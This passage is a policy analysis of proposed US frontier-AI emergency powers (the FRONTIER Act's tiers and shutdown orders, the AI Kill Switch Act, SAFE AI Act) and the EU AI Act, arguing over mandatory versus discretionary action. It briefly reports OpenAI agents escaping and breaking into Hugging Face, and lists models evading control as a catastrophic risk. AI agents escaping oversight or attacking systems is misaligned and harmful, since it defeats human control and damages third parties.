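The abruptness also caused problems abroad. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes White House clampdowns on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and growing unease among governments whose countries depend on American AI. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". Whitford's *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (2026) reports that in September Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the existing federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt".

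### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte have proposed an alternative, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its July text sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. The table takes its list of duties from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by Rep. Trahan's office.

| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
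|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Those with over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
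| Very large | Those with over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in the same period | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

These tiers resemble rungs but depend on a developer's size, so a developer doesn't move up when its model becomes more dangerous or its safeguards fail. Size is a reasonable way to decide who can afford an auditor. The revenue test is harder to defend, because a developer has to meet both conditions. Suppose a lab has spent $12 billion on research in three years, uses its models only internally and earns $40 million from consulting. It would be in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or report a catastrophic risk from internal use.

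Officials could adjust the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only upwards. If better methods let a developer match this year's 10²⁶-operation model with half the computing power, the new model would fall outside the law, and officials couldn't lower the threshold to cover it.

#### How an emergency order would work

The bill's strongest power applies to all three tiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,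 or evading control.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this requires the risk to be close, but not the catastrophe itself. A bold Secretary could therefore restrict a model as soon as tests showed that it could help build a weapon and its safeguards were weak, while a cautious one could wait for evidence that an attack was being prepared. The choice of reading could determine whether the Secretary can intervene early or only late, and the bill leaves it to the Secretary and eventually the courts.

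The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The table follows a hypothetical case in which the developer and the Secretary each use nearly all of the time allowed.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
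| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing, on the last day allowed |
| 40 | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional order would lapse, and the developer sues |
| 54 | The court must have set a schedule for the case |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show the developer the evidence and bears the burden of justifying the order. A final order needs a written finding. It can be renewed for up to another 90 days at a time, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. A federal court in Washington can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but suing doesn't suspend it. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones can bring up to ten years in prison.

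The developer's rights are weaker in the first six weeks because, apart from constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, it appears that the six-week suspension would never face ordinary judicial review, although the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts.

The bill's terms for ending an order are much better than those of the June restrictions. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria or the risk has passed, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. A developer would know what to fix and could prove it had done so.

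#### Little below the top rung

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that everything in the bill with "actual teeth" applies only at the level of catastrophic risk. That is slightly unfair, since a developer that breaks the reporting or auditing rules can be fined up to $1 million a day. But those fines are for failing to report or assess a danger, so a developer that does both properly can avoid them even if its safeguards are a level too weak.

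Under the bill, for example, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control, but the incident probably did not put 50 lives or $1 billion of property at risk. The bill would therefore have authorized no restriction unless the Secretary took the broad view of what the agents might do next.

An emergency order can be mild. The Secretary could limit it to certain users or functions, or allow a release only with specified safeguards. But the bill requires the same finding of imminent catastrophe for mild orders as for severe ones. Under a similar rule, a bank regulator could choose freely between a dividend ban and closure, but only after the bank was nearly insolvent.

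Very large developers would at least have a licensed outside verifier, which must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That is fast for a government process, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three days after they got out again, so the referral alone could have used up the available time. The Secretary then only has to consider acting. The emergency power in Section 8 requires written reasons for imposing an order but not for ignoring a referral. US bank law does the opposite at the bottom rung of its ladder, where a regulator has to justify leaving a bank open.

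The bill also assigns a lot of work to an office that doesn't exist yet. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum standards for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a changed model counts as new. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary, a political appointee, must consult the Under Secretary before making an emergency finding but can reject the advice.

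#### Trahan's November revisions

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revisions would let officials order a developer to make specific corrections, which could supply the ladder's missing middle steps. For example, officials could give a developer 30 days to repair a misuse filter and delay its next release if the repair failed an outside test.

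The new power will matter only if officials can use it before a risk becomes catastrophic and imminent, because the July text already requires an emergency order to describe any repair that would end the danger. The power also needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it, or a regulator could accept one promise after another, as bank regulators did with promises of new capital.

### Other proposals and the European Union

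The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, gives the decision to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Politico reports that it would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Its most useful provision may be the duty to build the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model before anyone needs them, since an immediate order doesn't help if engineers then need a week to find every copy.

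The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, says the bill would include mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties, and emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The bill's inside evaluators and limits on development could provide more intermediate steps than the July FRONTIER Act does. Its sponsors also want a federal minimum that states can exceed, while the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reporting.

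That difference matters in California, where the governor's office published recommendations on November 18 for mandatory baseline safety standards set by the state. The recommendations would also allow emergency shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, objects that the California and federal proposals assume somebody will recognize an imminent catastrophe but don't define the evidence that would trigger a shutdown.

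The EU is ahead of all of them, because its powers are already law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before that, it can open a "structured dialogue" and make the developer's promises legally binding. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

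The Commission therefore has a range of measures from negotiation to recall, which is closer to a ladder than anything in the July FRONTIER Act. But Article 93 does not require it to move from one measure to the next, or to act at all. European bank supervisors had similar freedom and mostly left their early intervention powers unused. The AI Act also barely covers models that a developer uses only internally, so the Commission might have no clear power over such a model until its release.

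| Measure | Trigger for restrictions | Who decides | Time limit | How a restriction ends | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | The developer meets the stated criteria, the risk passes, the order lapses or a court sets it aside | Pending in the House; revised text promised |
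| AI Kill Switch Act | Includes loss of control, hidden abilities, at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | Homeland Security secretary | None in Politico's account | Not covered in Politico's account | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | None in the sponsors' announcement | Not covered in the announcement | Outline only |
| California's recommendations | Emergency, not clearly defined | State authorities | None in Bureau of AI's account | Not covered in Bureau of AI's account | Recommendations only |
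| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Non-compliance, or serious concern about a systemic risk | European Commission | None fixed | No fixed test; binding promises can close a case | In force |

None of these measures requires a restriction when an indicator crosses a set level. More proposals are arriving, some of them stricter. On December 4 the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, proposed a ban on the most dangerous systems and independent testing of the most capable ones before anyone uses or deploys them.

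### Should a regulator have to act?

The main argument for mandatory action is that a regulator will find it very hard to restrict a valuable company. A leading AI developer has investors, large customers and government users who would complain about a suspension, while the people the suspension might protect wouldn't know who they were. The regulator would also hear that a foreign rival was catching up. A mandatory rule would at least let officials answer that the law left them no choice.

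A law can also outlast a change in political mood. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Since then, the federal government has worried more about overregulation and has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. A regulator with full discretion would probably have followed this shift, even if the models had become more dangerous. Congress can weaken a statute, as it did in 1994 when it dropped the numerical standards for how banks are run, but it has to do so openly.

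Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in a letter to Senate leaders with groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asks for a less automatic system in which the government sets safety standards it can enforce and independent audits are compulsory. This would stop companies from choosing their own rules, but an official could still overlook a violation.

The case against mandatory action is that the measures that would trigger it aren't good enough. If the trigger were a score of 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra would have crossed it on one test setup but not on the other. An AI regulator might also never find out whether a model it held back was dangerous.

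Making the response automatic can also distort the measurement that triggers it, as some European bank supervisors warned about their own scores. If a confirmed shortfall automatically delayed a product that earns millions of dollars a day, testers would face pressure not to confirm it. The rule would then move forbearance from the response to the testing, where outsiders are less likely to notice it.

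Discretion avoids some of these problems because an official can look at the whole case, ignore a misleading score and respond to a danger that no test covers. But the official can also be slow or favor one company over another. After the June restrictions, a developer could reasonably wonder whether its relationship with the administration mattered as much as its safeguards. That is a problem even if officials acted in good faith, because neither the company nor the public had a published standard for checking the decision.

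#### When a rule is worth its mistakes

The earlier made-up test flagged 13.5 models on average, of which 4 were dangerous and 9.5 were safe. Suppose a mandatory rule holds all of them, while an official with discretion frees nine in ten of the safe models but, under pressure, also one of the dangerous ones. The table compares a short hold with a long one, assuming each day on hold costs a developer $5 million.

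| | 10-day hold | 60-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of holding one safe model | $50 million | $300 million |
| Cost of holding safe models under the rule | $475 million | $2,850 million |
| Cost of holding safe models under discretion | $47.5 million | $285 million |
| Damage from the freed model above which the rule is better | $427.5 million | $2,565 million |

The short hold is the better candidate for a rule, because it would be worthwhile even if the dangerous model did much less damage. This result depends heavily on the official's judgement. If the official never released a dangerous model, discretion would always be better than a rule. The record of bank regulators gives little reason to trust officials' judgement that far.

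A sensible compromise would make the first response automatic and brief. If outside testers confirmed a shortfall, the developer would have to hold the release, or block the dangerous functions of a model already public, for ten days. Meanwhile, a different team would repeat the test. If the second test still found a shortfall, the restriction would continue until the developer fixed it, unless the regulator published reasons for an exception and a second authority agreed. This would protect developers from a long restriction based on one faulty test, and it would make any forbearance public.

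More severe restrictions need more judgement, since suspending all use of a model can harm people who depend on it. The law could still require a decision by a fixed date. The FRONTIER Act's hearing and court review would suit this stage well, if Congress also required an explanation for any refusal to act.

### What happens when time runs out

Deadlines can favour either the developer or the regulator. A restriction under the July FRONTIER Act lapses if the Secretary does nothing, while a developer on the illustrative ladder moves to a harsher rung if it does nothing.

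A provisional order should expire by default. The Secretary may have issued it on thin evidence, and a company shouldn't lose its main product indefinitely because an official is too busy to reconsider. Once outside testers have confirmed a danger, though, automatic expiry helps lobbyists, who only need to persuade the Secretary to let the order lapse.

Suppose a developer's servers are too easy to break into and the repair takes 210 days, as Heron's security project did. In the emergency-order timeline above, the final order would lapse on day 134, so the Secretary would have to make a new finding to keep the model restricted for the remaining 76 days. That finding should be easy to write if nothing about the model or its safeguards had changed, but needing a new one would also give the Secretary an opportunity to give in and let the restriction lapse.

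The law could keep the 90-day reviews but let the developer go straight to court if the Secretary misses one. The restriction would stay in place until the court ruled or an outside test showed that the repair had worked. A court deadline of, say, 30 days would keep the Secretary's delay from becoming an indefinite suspension.

Congress would also have to limit other ways of restricting a model, or officials could avoid these safeguards. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this by making section 8 the only route for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that a draft from Anthropic would likewise make the Commerce Department effectively the only agency able to stop a model. A single route gives developers a clear procedure, but if the Commerce secretary decided to wait,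 no other agency could step in on the same grounds.

The exclusivity clause covers only actions based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could avoid the hearing and the time limits by citing foreign access to American technology as its concern and sending another export-control letter.
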